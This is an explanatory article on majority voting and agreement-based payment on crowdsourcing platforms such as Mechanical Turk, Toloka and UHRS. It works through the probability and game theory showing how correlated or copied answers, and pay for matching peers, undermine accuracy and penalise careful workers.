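# Majority-vote quality control on crowdsourcing platforms and how automated answering corrupts it

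## Crowdsourcing platforms and the case for majority voting

A crowdsourcing platform is an online marketplace for small paid tasks, such as labelling a photograph, transcribing a recording or judging whether two product listings describe the same item. Requesters are the people or organisations that post the tasks and pay for the answers, and workers are the people, or accounts posing as people, that answer them. Most requesters never meet their workers and cannot check every answer by hand, so many use majority voting, which means giving the same question to several workers and keeping the answer that most of them gave. Some requesters also pay only the workers whose answers matched the majority. Both practices assume that workers who agree have each looked at the question and judged it. That assumption fails when the matching answers come from a script, from several accounts under one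 person's control, or from the same chatbot.

### Tasks, approval and rejection on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the most prominent of these platforms for two decades. Amazon originally built it for its own projects, which needed judgements that software of the time made badly, such as whether the text on a scanned Japanese page ran across or down, or which of several street photographs best showed a shop. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, announced a public test on 2 November 2005, according to the AWS blog post *Amazon's Mechanical Turk*. The platform stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) and earlier notices. Amazon gave no reason beyond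 an "assessment" of its services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

The work has moved elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer data-labelling companies and labour platforms, many of which focus on training and evaluating AI models and on specialist feedback. Mechanical Turk tasks typically paid a few cents, whereas The Next Web describes the newer firms as selling curated workforces and expert annotation. Mechanical Turk still serves as the model case here because much of the research on voting and payment used it and its procedure is simple.

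A requester wrote a question, which Amazon called a Human Intelligence Task (HIT), and set the reward, the time limit and the maximum number of workers who could answer it. AWS's *HIT attributes* calls this maximum MaxAssignments, and a requester who wanted a vote set it above one. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon described the early terms in ACM Queue in 2006. Rewards started at one cent, Amazon charged a further 10% fee, and the requester had to deposit the money in advance. The platform never gave the same task to the same worker twice, but in practice this rule applied to accounts, so a person with two accounts could still answer twice.

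Workers were paid for an answer only once it was approved. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, the requester had 30 days to decide, after which the platform approved the work automatically. This default still applied after the marketplace closed, and requesters had until 30 October 2026 to rule on the last submissions. A requester could reject an answer as wrong, badly completed or contrary to the instructions. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only work that showed no effort at all, because a worker should not lose pay over an honest misreading or an unclear question, but requesters were free to ignore this advice. Lilly Irani, who studied the platform while helping to build and maintain Turkopticon, a tool for its workers, pointed out in the magazine *Limn* that requesters could refuse payment at their own discretion and still keep the work.

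A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted. Requesters used this rate to decide who could take new tasks, and a minimum of 90% was common, as Barowy, Berger and McGregor noted in *AUTOMAN*, a paper on software for running crowd tasks. A worker who lost a payment of a few cents could therefore lose a good deal of later work as well.

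### Why requesters buy several answers

Requesters pay for answers they don't already know, which makes those answers hard to check. To grade a worker's label for a photograph, the requester has to look at the photograph, which takes about as long as labelling it. Gold questions, whose answers the requester knows in advance, can test a worker but leave the rest of that worker's answers unverified.

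Alternatively, a requester can put the same question to several workers. In ACM Queue, Barr and Cabrera give the example of asking five workers "Is there a dog in this picture?" As soon as three agree, the requester can accept their answer; if no answer wins out, the question is often ambiguous. The approach suited a market in which individual answers were cheap and imperfect. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied when such repeated labelling improves data for machine learning and when it does not. Outsourcing had by then made less-than-expert labels cheaply available. On Mechanical Turk, accuracy came close to meaning agreement with other workers. Irani quotes Peter Cohen, then a director at Amazon Web Services, for whom it meant giving "the most plural judgement".

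Plurality and truth are different things, and the case for treating one as a guide to the other rests on a short calculation. Take a question with two possible answers and suppose that each worker is right with probability *p*, whatever the other workers answer. Three workers produce a correct majority if all three are right, or if exactly two are right, and in the second case any one of the three can be the worker in error:

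P(correct majority of three) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. With five workers, a correct majority requires three, four or five correct votes, and its probability is *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)², or 0.837 at *p* = 0.7.

| Workers | One vote | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
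| 40% accurate, independent errors | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 70% accurate, fully shared errors | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The top row shows the appeal of majority voting. A requester can get a fairly reliable answer from unreliable ones without knowing who was right. The gains shrink as votes are added (the first two extra votes add 8.4 percentage points, the next two 5.3), but with enough votes the majority's accuracy gets arbitrarily close to 100%. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem of this kind in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, and assumes that voters are competent and independent. The other two rows of the table show what happens without these assumptions.

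Workers are competent if they are right more than half the time. Below that, each additional vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong, because votes accumulate around the wrong answer. Accuracy on the particular question matters, since workers who do well overall can do badly on a confusing one. *Theoretical Foundations of 𝛿-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2026) used a public collection of 108 bird photographs, each with yes-or-no labels from 39 Mechanical Turk workers. The labels were right 63.6% of the time on average, but on about a third of the photographs, fewer than half of the workers were right.

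Independence means that, given the true answer, one worker's mistake does not make another's any more likely. Suppose instead that three workers all copy from one source that is right 70% of the time. They are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is also right 70% of the time. The requester pays for three votes but gets no more accuracy than from one, and the same would hold for three hundred.

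The requester also cannot detect copied answers from the vote. If three workers answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is correct with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 92.7%, so unanimity is good grounds for confidence. If the answers are copied, every vote is unanimous and 30% of the results are wrong. Honest workers who have had no contact can also make the same mistake, since a blurred picture or a misleading instruction can lead many of them to the same wrong answer. Statistical methods that weight workers by their estimated accuracy can improve on a plain count, but the standard ones also assume independent errors.

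### Voting until one answer leads

A fixed number of votes is wasteful on easy questions and often too small on hard ones. Requesters can instead buy votes one at a time and stop when one answer leads by a set margin. With a margin of two, voting can end at 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 and so on. Users of Mechanical Turk knew this rule as "strong plurality" or "adaptive majority voting", and for a time it was one of the platform's standard task designs. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis call it δ-margin voting, where δ is the required lead. They calculated its accuracy and cost by treating the running lead as a gambler's winnings, which go up or down by one until they hit a limit on either side.

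The accuracy formula has a short proof. Swapping every vote in a sequence that ends with the correct answer ahead by δ gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by δ. The original has δ more correct votes and δ fewer incorrect ones, so it is more probable by a factor of (*p* / (1 − *p*))^δ. This holds for every such pair, so the same factor gives the odds that the final answer is correct. At 75% accuracy, a single vote has odds of 3 to 1. Requiring a lead of two raises the odds to 9 to 1 (90% accuracy) and takes 3.2 votes on average. A lead of three gives 27 to 1 (96.4%) and takes 5.6 votes, and a lead of four gives 81 to 1 (98.8%) and takes 7.8. As the required lead grows, errors fall exponentially while the average number of votes rises roughly linearly.

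Practitioners objected that a 7–2 result and a 6–1 result do not seem equally convincing, even though they have the same lead. If the requester knows *p*, the proof above shows that only the lead matters. But requesters seldom know *p*, and the extra dissenting vote is some evidence that the question is hard. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis therefore add a version of the rule that starts from a rough prior belief about the workers' accuracy and revises it with each vote, so that a longer vote with the same lead gives a lower estimate of quality.

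They also compared the rule with fixed panels by drawing votes at random from the real labels for the bird photographs, a thousand times per photograph. Waiting for a lead of two gave the right answer 70.8% of the time and took 3.41 votes on average. A five-worker panel that stopped once its majority was settled was equally accurate but took 3.86 votes, so the rule saved about 12%. Requiring a lead of four took ten votes per photograph and raised accuracy only to 75.5%, because a stricter rule makes the wrong answer more likely on photographs that most workers mislabel. On one photograph that just 36% of workers had labelled correctly, a lead of two produced the right answer in 24% of runs and a lead of six in 3%.

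The simulation drew each vote at random, so the votes were independent by construction. It confirms the formulas but provides little evidence about how independent real workers are. A separate test with synthetic votes is more informative on that question. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis kept average accuracy at 75% and the required lead at three votes, and let each vote repeat the previous one with a certain probability. With no repetition, the outcome was right 96.0% of the time. This fell to 94.3% at a repetition rate of 10%, 91.5% at 20% and 88.4% at 30%. Voting also ended sooner when votes repeated one another, because copies build up a lead quickly, so the requester bought fewer votes when more were needed. Large differences in skill between workers, by contrast, hardly mattered as long as average accuracy stayed the same.

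They advise hiding earlier votes from later workers or requiring a larger lead. Hiding earlier votes prevents workers from following them, but does not prevent workers from all consulting the same outside source. A larger lead helps only as long as some of the votes remain independent, because if every vote repeats the first, a lead of ten is only as accurate as a single vote.

### Choosing an answer and choosing whom to pay

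Besides using agreement to choose the final answer, as described above, a requester can use it to decide who gets paid. The two uses are easy to confuse. An agreement payment is any rule that makes a worker's pay or approval depend on matching other workers. As early as 2006, Barr and Cabrera suggested in ACM Queue that requesters might use the plurality check to decide which submissions to approve.

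AutoMan, the software that Barowy and colleagues built, did both automatically. In one recorded run, it asked workers which of five cartoon characters did not belong with the others. It began with three workers, because three people guessing at random among five options all agree one time in 25, which is below the 5% risk of error the program allowed. Two workers chose SpongeBob SquarePants and the third chose Kermit. AutoMan then requested three more answers and required five matching votes out of six. When the sixth answer arrived, SpongeBob had five votes. AutoMan returned that answer and paid the five workers who had given it. Four received six cents each, and the fifth received twelve for taking a task reposted at double pay. The worker who chose Kermit was not paid and received a rejection notice that gave the reason.

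The threshold in that run guards against random guessing, but not against five workers who agree because they share a mistake or a source. AutoMan could have kept SpongeBob as the answer and still paid all six workers, which is closer to what AWS recommended for people who had made an honest effort. Withholding the six cents made the run cheaper, which Barowy and colleagues count as an advantage of the design, but it also made each worker's pay depend on the other workers' answers.

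## How workers are paid for agreeing with each other

Barowy and colleagues had to program AutoMan's payment rule themselves, but Mechanical Turk also offered requesters a ready-made rule until the platform closed in September 2026. This setting, called SimplePlurality, compared workers' answers to the same task and could approve or reject each worker according to how often the answers matched. Amazon documented it in enough detail that anyone can work through it by hand.

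### SimplePlurality step by step

A Mechanical Turk task could contain several questions, and the requester chose which ones to compare. Amazon's software compared the answers as text. According to Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, it ignored spaces at the start and end but otherwise required an exact match, so a difference in capitalization or a stray full stop made two answers different. A worker who ticked boxes A and B did not match one who ticked only A. Answers longer than 256 characters did not count, and Amazon advised requesters not to use the setting with free text.

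The software then calculated three percentages. The question agreement score was the share of workers who gave the most common answer to a question. If that share passed a threshold chosen by the requester, the question had an agreed answer. The task agreement score was the share of questions with an agreed answer. The worker agreement score counted only those questions, and was the share on which a particular worker had given the agreed answer.

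In Amazon's example, three workers answer four questions about what is evidently an item of clothing:

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Agreed answer | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat | 66% |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue | 66% |
| C | large | large | large | large | 100% |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | none | n/a |
| **Worker score** | **100%** | **66%** | **66%** | | |

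Three of the four questions have an agreed answer, so the task score is 75%. Suppose the requester approves workers who score at least 70% and rejects the rest. Worker 1 earns the reward. Workers 2 and 3 earn nothing, although each gave the agreed answer to two of the three questions. The requester keeps all twelve answers but pays only for Worker 1's four. With only three questions counted, the possible scores are 0, 33, 66 and 100%, so a worker must match every agreed answer to reach the 70% threshold.

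The calculation does not depend on what the garment actually was. If it was a sweater, Worker 2 gave the only right answer to question A and still loses the money. On question D, all three workers seem to have meant the same thing, and their spelling did not count against them only because each spelled it differently. If two of them had typed "fur", the third would have lost a point for a typing error.

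The outcome also depends on how strictly the requester defines agreement on a question. Amazon's figures imply a question threshold below 66%. If the requester raised it to 70%, only question C would have an agreed answer. All three workers, including the two rejected under the lower threshold, would then score 100% and earn the reward, while the task score would fall to 25%.

The thresholds for approving and rejecting were separate, and both were optional. A requester could approve at 80%, reject below 40% and review the cases in between, or leave both blank and use the software only to pick out answers. If the task score was too low, the software could offer the task to another worker, up to a maximum the requester set.

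Requesters could also tell the software to ignore workers who had failed gold questions. In one design in Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, three workers screen twenty photographs for inappropriate content. The requester already knows the answers for five and approves anyone who gets at least four of those right. For the other fifteen, the software checks for agreement only among the workers who passed. Pay in this design depends on the gold questions, and agreement determines which answers to keep.

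A second Amazon design asks two workers to categorize a product and brings in a third if they disagree. *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes a version that also determines pay. As in AutoMan, the software pays the workers who agree and refuses to pay the one who disagrees, though it may reserve the deciding vote for a better-qualified worker.

### What a rejection costs the worker

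When a requester rejects a task, the lost reward is usually the smallest part of the damage to the worker. A worker with 990 approved tasks and 10 rejected ones has an approval rate of 99%. If a requester then rejects 20 five-cent tasks because the answers differed from the majority, the worker loses one dollar and the approval rate drops to 990/1,020, or 97.1%. Returning to 99% takes 99 approvals for every rejection, or 2,970 for all 30, so the worker must complete another 1,980 tasks without a rejection.

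Barowy and colleagues described a minimum approval rate of 90% as typical, but most requesters later refused workers below 99%, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Many also required a long record of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, estimated that workers spent about two and a quarter months of full-time effort on badly paid tasks before they qualified for better ones. Workers whose approval rate fell went back to the same kind of task to raise it.

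Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) quotes a worker whose approval rate fell to 96% after one requester rejected about 57 tasks, and who still needed about 5,000 more approved tasks to return to 99%. That figure is roughly right, since with 57 rejections, a 96% rate implies about 1,370 approvals and a 99% rate requires 5,643, a difference of nearly 4,300.

The worker does not say what rule the requester used, but a strict majority rule would produce rejections steadily, even among careful people. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability *p*. The other two outvote a given worker whenever they both choose the opposite answer:

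P(outvoted) = (1 − *p*)*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy, each worker is outvoted on 9% of tasks. Someone who did only tasks of this kind, for requesters who rejected every minority answer, would have an approval rate of about 91%. Keeping a 99% approval rate would require all three workers to be about 99% accurate. The outvoted worker is right in a fraction 1 − *p* of cases, so at 90% accuracy one rejection in ten is of a correct answer.

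A requester who noticed such a mistake could reverse the rejection, but AWS allowed this only for work submitted in the previous 30 days. Agreement may also have mattered less visibly. Turkopticon reads Amazon's patents as suggesting that the platform itself gave workers hidden tests, compared their answers with those of others, and used such evaluations to guess which accounts belonged to "bad actors". Amazon could suspend those accounts with the earnings still in them. However, patents are better evidence of what a company considered than of what it ran.

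### Agreement rules on Toloka and UHRS

Toloka, another data-labelling platform, has a similar rule with different consequences. Toloka's *Majority vote* explains that the requester chooses how many matching answers make a majority, say three out of five. Once all five workers have answered, the platform calculates the percentage of each worker's recent answers that matched the majority, and labels those answers "correct". The requester can have the platform record that percentage as the worker's "skill", suspend the worker, or ban the worker from one project or all of the requester's projects. In one of Toloka's sample settings, a worker who has given at least three answers and matched the majority on fewer than 65% loses access to the project, so two mismatches in the first three answers are enough.

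Toloka's majority rule mainly filters who may work. None of the listed actions refuses payment for a mismatched answer, and the only one that directly affects payment favours the worker by accepting everything they have submitted. Agreement can still affect pay indirectly. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* suggests using the percentage of matching answers to assign skill levels and reward workers, and it recommends higher pay for those with high skill. Toloka last updated its description of the majority rule in July 2023, so it may not reflect the rule as it stands in 2026.

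Toloka also warned requesters that the rule fails on some tasks, such as one in which workers either pick at least three of twenty categories or report that the image failed to load. Few workers will choose exactly the same categories, so most majorities will come from tasks where everyone reported a missing image. Some of those reports will be true, but others will come from workers who are rushing.

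Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), which workers reach through companies such as Clickworker and Appen's CrowdGen, compares workers more loosely. According to Clickworker's *Why was I blocked from working on a HitApp*, the owner of a task may block a worker whose overall distribution of answers strongly deviates from the average of all other workers. A worker can match that distribution without giving the same answers. If most workers say "yes" to the same 20 pages out of 100, someone who instead says "yes" to 20 of the other 80 has the same distribution but disagrees with them on 40 pages. A careful worker who receives an unusual batch, however, could look suspicious.

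UHRS also uses agreement to filter workers, not to set their pay. CrowdGen's *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform* describes a set rate for each type of task and hidden test questions that measure accuracy. Task owners can also restrict entry to workers with good scores elsewhere on the platform, so a poor record limits the work they can get later, much as a low approval rate did on Mechanical Turk. Both companies present UHRS as an active platform, but neither dates its account of the rules, so these pages don't show which checks Microsoft uses in 2026.

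### What workers object to

In guidelines for academic requesters, now hosted by Turkopticon (2014), Mechanical Turk workers asked researchers not to reject anyone "solely based on majority rules", even if the researchers used majorities in their own analyses. The workers accepted voting as a way to choose an answer and objected only to using it to decide whom to pay.

Most of the other evidence concerns rejection for any reason. For *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman asked workers what a workers' bill of rights should contain, and 35 of 67 respondents felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. For *Taking a HIT* (2016), McInnis, Cosley and colleagues collected 1,092 comments on Amazon's terms of use from 391 American workers. Of these comments, 437 dealt with rejection, partly because two of the discussion topics were about rejected work; those two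 topics produced 303 of the 437. Workers thought it fair for a requester to reject careless or dishonest answers, but they complained of faulty tasks, unstated standards and requesters who never replied.

The complaint about standards applies to a majority rule because the standard is a set of answers the worker cannot see. The worker with 57 rejections had been labelling pictures and wanted to know whether a tiger still counted if the image was blurred but the animal recognisable. The worker wrote to the requester several times and got no reply. Reasonable people could disagree about the tiger, and if payment depended on agreement, workers who chose the less popular answer would not be paid.

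*Mining Crowdsourcing Problems from Discussion Forums of Workers* (Nouri, Wachsmuth and Engels, 2020) gives some evidence that workers are unhappy about more than rejection. Unfair rejection and unanswered messages dominated the 33 articles it reviewed. But when the researchers used software to sort 8,610 negative reviews of requesters by topic, the main complaints were about task design, including underestimated workloads, broken pages, low pay and invasions of privacy. Turkopticon's organisers, however, surveyed and interviewed workers directly and found that mass rejection was their chief concern, as it had been ten years earlier.

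McInnis and colleagues report that the risk of rejection also led workers to avoid unfamiliar requesters and prefer short tasks with obvious standards. Some focused on avoiding rejection rather than on the work itself, for example by using a character counter to meet a minimum length.

### Why requesters pay by agreement anyway

Requesters automate decisions about pay mainly because individual review costs more than the work. Dahn Tamir, who posted tasks on a large scale, told Irani and Silberman that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker had earned, and that the process "has to function on autopilot as an algorithmic system". The head of a crowdsourcing start-up told them that many complaints might lead the company to revise its rule, though it would rarely change past decisions.

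Requesters can use gold questions instead, but someone has to write them, keep them up to date and pay workers to answer them. Toloka therefore advised requesters with a limited budget to combine a worker's accuracy on gold questions with the worker's agreement with the majority. Silberman and Irani criticise the way requesters use the threat of rejection, but concede that it deterred workers from submitting useless answers relatively well.

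*Analyzing Costs and Accuracy of Validation Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Hirth, Hoßfeld and Tran-Gia, 2012) compares the price of majority checking with that of the control-group method. In the control-group method, one worker does the task and several others judge whether the result is acceptable. If most of them approve it, the requester pays the first worker; otherwise, another worker redoes the task.

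Hirth and colleagues found that, in a single round of checking, both methods reach the right verdict equally often when the groups are the same size. Because the control group sends rejected work back, the work it accepts can be better than a majority's, though this requires extra rounds. In their model, with a 30% error rate among all workers and groups of five, a majority is right 83.7% of the time, while a result the control group accepts is right about 92% of the time.

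The cheaper method depends on the task. In the model, the requester's cost is wages plus a penalty for each piece of bad work paid for and each piece of good work refused, since an unpaid worker may not return. When a routine task and a check each pay one unit, majority voting always costs less. If nobody makes a mistake, five votes cost five units, while one task and five checks cost six.

A control group, in which several workers check one worker's answer, becomes cheaper than a majority vote when the task is expensive and checking it is cheap. Hirth and colleagues give the example of a forum post that costs five units to write and one unit per check. Without errors, five posts cost 25 units, while one post with five checks costs 10. The control group stayed cheaper at every error rate they examined. When each check also cost five units, the control group was cheaper only if more than 52%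 of answers were wrong.

Reliable workers made the largest difference. At a 40% error rate, a control group needed about 40 people to reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and the forum post cost a total of around 57 units. Using workers who made no errors could save about 95% of the cost of checking a crowd with that error rate to a 99% standard. This gives requesters a financial reason to screen workers by approval rate, but the same screening makes each mistaken rejection expensive for the worker.

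These savings depend on Hirth and colleagues' assumptions that cheaters answer at random and that the crowd is too large for workers to know one another. If five workers instead copy the same source, their majority answer is only as reliable as that source, and the requester pays all five even when the answer is wrong.

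## Why the answer that pays can differ from the answer that is right

When pay depends on matching other people's answers, a worker can earn more by predicting those answers than by answering at random, which is what Hirth and colleagues assumed cheating workers do. The prediction may differ from the worker's own view of the question. Game theory, which studies choices whose payoff depends on what others choose, makes it possible to calculate when the two differ.

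### Output agreement as a game

The simplest way to pay for agreement is called output agreement. Two workers answer the same question without talking to each other. If their answers match, each earns, say, ten cents. Otherwise, neither earns anything. The requester never checks the answers against the facts, so the facts affect a worker's pay only by influencing the other worker's answer.

A worker's strategy gives an answer for everything the worker might see. The honest strategy is to look at the question and report what you think. A best response is a strategy that earns the most on average, given the other worker's strategy. Two strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither worker can earn more by changing strategy alone.

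That definition does not require accuracy. Two workers can be in equilibrium while getting every question wrong, as long as they give the same wrong answers.

### A worked example with harmful posts

Suppose a requester wants workers to mark social-media posts as "harmful" or "harmless", and 30% of the posts are harmful. A worker notices the harm in 40% of harmful posts and wrongly sees harm in 5% of harmless ones. Workers know these rates, and they make mistakes independently of one another on any given post. An honest worker answers "harmful" after noticing harm and "harmless" otherwise.

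Of 1,000 posts, 300 are harmful, and the worker notices harm in 120 of them. The worker also mistakenly sees harm in 35 of the 700 harmless posts. Since 120 of the 155 posts in which the worker sees harm are harmful, a worker who sees harm in a post can be 77% sure that it is harmful, and the accurate answer is "harmful".

The worker's chance of earning the reward, however, depends on how often an honest peer will also say "harmful" on those 155 posts. The peer says "harmful" on 40% of the 120 harmful posts (48) and 5% of the 35 harmless ones (just under two). "Harmful" therefore matches on about 50 of the 155 posts, or 32%, while "harmless" matches on the other 68%. A worker who is 77% sure that a post is harmful can more than double the chance of pay by calling it harmless.

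When the worker notices nothing harmful in a post, the honest answer is also the one more likely to be paid, because "harmless" matches an honest peer about 88% of the time. But a worker paired with an honest peer earns the most by answering "harmless" to every post. This earns the reward on 845 posts in 1,000, compared with 790 for honest answers, and doesn't require reading the posts.

Being more certain would not change the worker's choice. Even if the worker is sure that a post is a known scam, an honest peer has only a 40% chance of noticing, so "harmless" still pays better on average. With these two answers, "harmful" pays better only if the worker expects the peer to choose it more than half the time.

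Paying the majority of a larger group softens the problem without removing it. With three workers, someone who has noticed harm needs just one of the other two to agree. If both are honest, "harmful" ends up in the majority 52% of the time and "harmless" 88%. (The two figures add up to more than 100% because either answer wins when the other two workers disagree.)

The requester loses information that honest answers would have supplied. Three honest workers who vote by majority catch only 35% of harmful posts, because most workers miss the harm. If the requester instead reviewed every post that at least one of the three had flagged, they would find 78% of the harmful posts, but would also have to review 14% of the harmless ones. The additional harmful posts are found through lone "harmful" answers, which a worker paid for agreement has reason to withhold.

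### Why one fixed answer pays more than honesty

The peer can make the same calculation. If the first worker answers "harmless" to everything, the peer does best by doing the same, and both earn the reward on all 1,000 posts. This is an equilibrium because neither worker can gain by switching alone. A worker who says "harmful" while the other says "harmless" gets nothing. The requester pays in full and lets through all 300 harmful posts.

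Both workers also match every time if they agree on any other fixed answer, such as always saying "harmful" or always ticking the first box. They need some way to settle on the same answer, and in this example the most common one is an obvious candidate.

| Strategies of the two workers | Answers that match |
|---|---|
| Both honest | 79.0% |
| One honest, one always "harmless" | 84.5% |
| Both always "harmless" | 100% |
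| Both always "harmful" | 100% |

When workers are more accurate, honesty is more stable, but a fixed answer still pays more. Suppose workers noticed harm in 80% of harmful posts instead of 40%. A worker who noticed harm and said "harmful" would then match an honest peer 70% of the time, so honesty would be a best response to honest peers. But two honest workers would still match on only 84% of posts, while workers who all gave the same fixed answer would always match, because honest workers can make mistakes or disagree.

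The problem extends beyond output agreement. Peer prediction rules also score workers against one another, but they set payments so that honesty is an equilibrium. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that everyone reporting one fixed signal can also be an equilibrium under these rules, and that honesty typically does not have the highest expected payoff. Workers can also manipulate a rule that pays them for matching the system's final answer instead of a single peer's, according to *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, which proposes another peer-based rule.

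### Common knowledge and private knowledge

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives a general account of what a requester can learn from workers who play this game well. It starts from the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in 2004. The game showed two players the same image and gave them points when both typed the same word, and it collected labels for over a hundred million images. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

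Waggoner and Chen model any task in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. In a transcription task, for example, the distance between two answers could be the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. They proved that such a game always has an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. The equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone earns less.

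A fact is common knowledge, as the term is used here, if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If both can tell dogs from other animals, and both are aware of this, then "dog" is common knowledge. If only one of them can recognise a dachshund, that expertise is private knowledge and has no effect on the answer in this equilibrium.

In the harmful-post example, the workers have very little common knowledge about any particular post. Each has an impression of it, but neither can be sure what the other noticed. They share only the general fact that 30% of posts are harmful, which makes "harmless" the most likely answer for every post. The equilibrium in Waggoner and Chen's theorem is therefore the same as the one in which nobody reads the posts.

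Changing the payment formula cannot always remove this limit. Waggoner and Chen also proved that no scheme that pays workers without checking the facts can guarantee a strict equilibrium that draws on more than common knowledge, unless the designer assumes something about who knows what, such as how workers' observations are related. In their proof, one worker is well informed and the peers learn nothing about the question. The peers answer the same way whatever the truth is, so the informed worker's most profitable answer doesn't depend on the truth either. They also proved that, under very weak conditions, every scheme has equilibria in which nobody reveals anything.

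Saying that output agreement "elicits common knowledge" is therefore a statement about one equilibrium, and workers may end up in a worse one. Waggoner and Chen illustrate this with a question that has two possible answers, here called A and B, and three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Right answer | What worker 1 knows | What worker 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A | it is situation 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
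| 2 | 35% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is situation 3 |

Worker 1 always knows the right answer. Worker 2 knows it only in situation 3, and otherwise considers A slightly more likely than B (40 to 35). If worker 2 answers honestly, they say A in situations 1 and 2. When worker 1 knows that the answer is B, the chance that worker 2 will say A is therefore 35 out of 60, or 58%. Worker 1 does better by saying A even then, and so says A in every situation. Worker 2's best response is to do the same.

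The two workers have reached an equilibrium in which both always answer A, although B is right 60% of the time. In situation 3, both say A even though they are certain that the answer is B. Always answering B would also have been an equilibrium, and the one that reflects their common knowledge, but their reasoning led them to A instead. Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be made as extreme as one likes, with B almost always right and both workers always answering A.

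Back-and-forth reasoning leads to a better result for some numerical questions. If workers estimate an average, such as the expected number of cells in a microscope image, and the penalty is the squared distance between their answers, the reasoning converges on the common-knowledge estimate. This convergence isn't guaranteed when workers choose the most likely label, and much crowd work consists of choosing labels.

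### Who loses

Experts lose out because their answers are unusual. In a game with free text, an expert who recognizes a woodcock can type "bird", which is true but less useful. A task with fixed options may offer no vaguer true answer, so the expert has to choose between a correct answer and a popular one.

Careful workers can lose in the same way even without special knowledge. In the harmful-posts example, three workers are each paired with an honest peer who notices 40% of the harm. The first never reads the posts, the second is an average honest worker, and the third is careful and notices 90% of the harm while making no more false alarms than the others.

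| Worker | Correct answers | Answers that earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "harmless" | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| Honest, notices 40% of harm | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Honest, notices 90% of harm | 93.5% | 76.0% |

The workers' ranking by pay is the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. The careful worker loses money on the harmful posts that the peer misses, and presumably spends longer reading. Where agreement also decides approval, as on Mechanical Turk, the same mismatches would lower the careful worker's approval rate. The reversal depends on harm being hard to notice, because if peers caught most of it, extra care would increase a worker's pay.

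When pay depends on agreement, workers with minority tastes earn less for answering honestly, even though no answer to a question of taste is wrong. Suppose 60% of workers find a joke funny and 40% do not. If everyone else is honest, a worker who dislikes the joke matches a random peer 40% of the time by saying so and 60% of the time by pretending to like it. If all the dissenters pretend, the requester records that 100% of workers found the joke funny and loses the variation the survey was meant to measure.

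### Workers who learned to coordinate

These predictions are about people who calculate, but real workers may simply answer the question. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Trick or Treat* (2014), using a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks each child what they got and pays them according to what they and the others claim.

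Workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules. Each then played one of the children, usually for 20 rounds with the same two or three others. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of the group's earlier claims. They earned $1.00 for taking part plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games under five payment rules.

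| Payment per round | If all are honest | If all make the same claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on M&M's pays $1.50, on gummy bears $1.20 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Any match pays $1.50, any mismatch $0.10 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, designed so that unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
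| Four players, designed so that unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% became unanimous, none settled on honesty |
| Flat $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

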